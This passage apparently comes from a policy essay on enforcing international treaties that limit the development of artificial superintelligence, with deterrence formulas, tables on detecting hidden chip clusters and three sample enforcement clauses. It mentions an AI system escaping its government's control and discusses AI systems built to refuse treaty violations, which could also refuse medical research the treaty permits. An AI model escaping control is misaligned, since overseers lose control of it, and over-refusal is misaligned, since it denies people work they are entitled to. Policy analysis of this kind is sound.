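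The result changes quickly if winning alone becomes more attractive. If the only state that races gets a payoff of 9, *p* must exceed one half. If it gets 10 or more, racing is at least as good as restraint whatever the other state does, so trust no longer helps. The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that victory would be dangerous for the winner. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that might not hold back. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if it doesn't, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds ASI. Better verification could reverse that choice by convincing the government that the chance of China building ASI was below 10 per cent.

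Katzke and Futerman write that the "specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". They still rely on the possibility that rivals would attack, which is much the same threat that Article XII puts in writing. In effect, they argue for good verification and silence about penalties. Koremenos's work on informal punishment suggests that such silence can deter only while some powerful state is willing to respond.

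### Reputation and the conditions for lifting limits

Finke assumes that no country can switch off another's chips and that great powers would face only minor material penalties. The main reason to comply would then be to protect one's reputation. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which is uncertain.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why concern for reputation may be too weak to make a government keep its promise. They study whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, but their reasoning also applies to a promise not to build it. A loss of trade or trust that seems serious today may seem trivial to a government that expects AI to multiply its wealth and power. An aggressive government could keep its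 promise until it was strong enough to break it. Leaders also change, so one government's sincere promise may not restrain the next. Patell and Guest think promises are easier to believe if other countries doubt that AI would give anyone such an advantage.

Finke writes about how limits on advanced AI should end. None of the treaties he surveyed specifies the conditions that would fulfill its purpose and end it. He proposes a cap on computing power that would apply immediately, but leaves the conditions for raising it to be set later because researchers do not agree on how to tell when AI development is safe. An exact test would also encourage companies to satisfy its wording without serving its purpose.

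A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions. If the parties cannot agree on them by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. This favours governments that want to build more powerful AI, since any of them could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. The MIRI draft favours governments that want to keep the limits, since it has no expiry date and any of them could block a permanent relaxation, which requires consensus in the Council.

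The two proposals also differ on notice of withdrawal. Finke recommends four months, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that parties can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, to protect the remaining parties by allowing time to dismantle the withdrawing party's clusters.

### When the gain is large and the response may come late

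The deterrence condition, *d* × *r* × *S* > *G*, assumes that others can still punish a state after its breach succeeds. With ASI, punishment at that point might be impossible or useless. A state with a decisive military advantage could ignore sanctions, and punishing a government would do nothing about an AI system that had escaped its control. The response would therefore have to stop the project before it succeeded.

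Let *q* be the chance that other states detect the project and stop it in time. If they do, the violator gains nothing and pays *S*. If they don't, it gains *G* and pays nothing. The threat then deters a breach when

**q × S > (1 − q) × G**

which means that *q* must be greater than *G* / (*G* + *S*). The next table compares the two kinds of response, with *S* at 30 as before.

| Gain from a breach (G) | Chance of punishment afterwards must exceed | Chance of stopping it in time must exceed |
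|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 30 | Impossible | 0.50 |
| 100 | Impossible | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | Impossible | 0.97 |

The threat of stopping a project can deter a state even when the gain would be very large, because a failed project brings no gain. But the response must be close to certain. If the chance of detecting the project in time is 0.8, the chance of a response (*r*) must exceed 0.96 to deter a breach worth 100. An unclear clause that leads governments to estimate *r* at between 0.3 and 0.6 would fall far short. If the breach is worth 1,000, even a perfectly clear clause fails, and only better detection or a lower gain (*G*) can help. Katzke and Futerman's argument is about lowering *G*, because leaders who expect to lose control of an ASI have less to gain from building one.

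Detection would depend mainly on tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. They warn that developers may learn to train one model across many small sites, and that most verification methods need years of research, although inspectors with physical access could often do the same work sooner. Tracking would start with many chips unaccounted for, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

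The time available to respond depends on the size of the hidden cluster. The figures below use Scher and colleagues' estimates of training speed. The third column is for a run of 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the training limit.

| Cluster, in H100 chips | Time to reach the limit of 10²⁴ | Time to reach 100 times the limit | Ease of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
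| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Possibly difficult |

A cluster of 10,000 chips could pass the limit before the accused government had to acknowledge a complaint under Article XI. Passing the limit would not by itself produce ASI, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. The same cluster would need about four months to reach 100 times the limit, which leaves time for a complaint and an inspection if someone notices early. A drafter should therefore tie the response to early signs, such as missing chips, an undeclared cluster or a refused inspection, because a response that requires proof of a completed training run may come too late.

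### Threats with a deliberately unclear threshold

Some proposals give a role to middle powers, meaning countries with real influence but no leading AI industry. These countries would announce that they will act against an ASI project but deliberately leave unclear how far the project must go before they do. A developer that knows the exact threshold can work right up to it, so leaving it unclear may lead the developer to stop earlier. The countries making the threat also avoid arguing over a number.

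Suppose that a developer can take ten steps towards ASI, each worth 1 to it, and thinks the threshold is equally likely to be at any of them. The first step then has a one in ten chance of crossing the threshold. If crossing it has an even chance of provoking a response that would set the developer back by 30, the expected loss from the first step is 1.5, which exceeds the step's value. If the chance of a response is only one in five, the expected loss is 0.6, and the developer goes ahead. The possible gains from later steps would give it even more reason to proceed. Ambiguity about the threshold therefore helps only if the threat is already credible, and a middle power would find it hard to make a credible threat against the United States or China.

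*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a similar situation in which countries hold back AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher think it can remain stable only if countries can see one another's projects clearly and disrupt them. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology but weak enough to let rival governments in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. An unclear threshold could add to that risk, because a developer might cross it without knowing.

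### AI systems built to follow treaties

Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems, given a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. If it worked, compliance would depend less on punishment, because a government that wanted to cheat would have to do so without these systems' help or have someone retrain them.

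Diplomats can leave the meaning of a clause unsettled for years, but an AI system that has to act on the clause needs an interpretation of it. For example, the MIRI draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI". A system asked to make a training method more efficient must either do the work or refuse. If each government built its own interpretation into its systems, American and Chinese systems could apply opposite rules to thousands of tasks a day, and each government might conclude that the other was cheating. Designing systems to refuse all doubtful work would avoid this conflict, but they might also refuse medical research that the draft permits.

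A drafter could require such systems to stop in doubtful cases and refer the question to a named office. The MIRI draft already assigns a division of its technical body to clarify which research is restricted. Before signing, negotiators could also give both countries' systems the same borderline cases and compare the answers. Different answers would point to wording that needs attention. Negotiators who had left the wording ambiguous on purpose would not welcome this test, since it would expose the disagreement the wording was meant to hide.

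### The cost of waiting

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that one measure of AI task length doubles about every four months. The measure, which comes from METR, is the length of the tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If negotiators deferred enforcement for two years and the trend held, that length would double six times, for example from one hour to 64 hours.

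The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. The institute's more exact figure of 4.2 months gives a factor of about 52. The length of tasks that AI completes half the time, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which would give a factor of only 11. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which would give almost 300.

The measure has other limits. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so confirming a 64-hour result would require new ones. The tasks are mostly in software, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. An agreement that restricted training might also slow the trend. The calculation therefore fits a deferral that leaves AI development unrestricted in the meantime much better than it fits Finke's proposal, under which the cap applies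 from the beginning.

A second trend affects enforcement more directly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, or nine over two years. To keep banning the same models after two years, negotiators would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁴ to about 10²³ operations, and inspectors would have to monitor clusters of two H100 chips instead of 16. Two of these chips cost about $60,000 in 2025, so far more people and companies could own such a cluster. The draft restricts research for this reason, but the restriction would begin only when the agreement did.

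If the chance of detecting a project in time (*q*) fell from 0.8 to 0.7 during the delay, a breach worth 100 would become impossible to deter, because deterring it requires *q* to exceed 0.77.

Scher and colleagues also describe a hypothetical, undated path to their agreement in stages. It starts with joint declarations, followed by secure communication channels similar to the one the United States and China announced in September 2026. The ban on large training runs takes effect only in the fourth stage. If the first three stages took a year each, the task measure would double nine times in that period, increasing by a factor of 512. Some delay may still be useful, because Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring devices on chips to need two to five more years of development. But governments could follow Finke's suggestion and have limits in force during that time, with inspectors doing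 the work by hand.

### Three sample clauses

The following clauses would fit an agreement with the MIRI draft's training limits and two-member Council. An open clause might read: "The parties shall take necessary and proportionate measures against any training run that threatens the purpose of this agreement."

A deferred clause with a default might read: "The Council shall adopt measures against violations within 180 days of entry into force. Until it does, no party shall permit a training run above 10²² operations."

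An explicit clause might read: "If inspectors report a training run above 10²⁴ operations, or a party refuses them entry to a site for 24 hours, that party shall switch off the cluster or site within 12 hours. If it does not, all other parties shall stop supplying it with AI chips and chip-making equipment until inspectors confirm that it has complied. The Council may end these measures earlier by consensus."

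| Question | Open | Deferred with a default | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Each party | The Council, by consensus | Inspectors |
| By what standard? | "Threatens the purpose" | None until the Council acts | 10²⁴ operations, or 24 hours without entry |
| What response? | "Necessary and proportionate measures" | None until the Council acts | Shutdown, then loss of supplies |
| Duty or permission? | Duty | Duty to adopt measures | Duty |
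| By when? | None | 180 days to adopt them | 12 hours, then immediately |

The open clause is the easiest to sign and covers dangers that nobody has foreseen. It also lets a government act quickly if it is able and willing. But governments would disagree about how likely a response was, and the table of gains suggests that this disagreement would make the clause fail if a breach offered large gains.

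The deferred clause gives governments time to negotiate penalties without leaving training unrestricted. Until they agree, a temporary limit stops even medium-sized training runs, so American and Chinese companies would press their governments to finish. But the pressure would be uneven. If American companies had more such runs planned, China could hold out for better terms. Some governments might also come to like the stricter temporary limit and never agree on penalties. Until they did, a state that broke the limit would face no specified response, so the clause should include at least a provisional one.

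The explicit clause gives the highest *r*, because the supply cut follows without a vote and the accused cannot veto it. Like the Iran snapback, it makes continuing the penalty the default. An accused government would probably respond by disputing the inspectors' report. The United States and China might both refuse to sign a text that lets inspectors close their data centres, and a mistaken report could interrupt legitimate work. In the short run, the penalty would do little to a country that makes its own chips or already has enough to finish its project. The penalty raises *S* over several years but might not raise *q* at all.

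Because of that last weakness, even the explicit clause may need a stronger measure behind it. A drafter could make reversible steps, such as shutting down a computing cluster, automatic and leave only the use of force to later judgement. If an accusation proves false, a government can switch the cluster back on, but it cannot undo an air strike. The parties would still argue about force, but they could begin with a fairly easy question, such as whether a government let the inspectors in.
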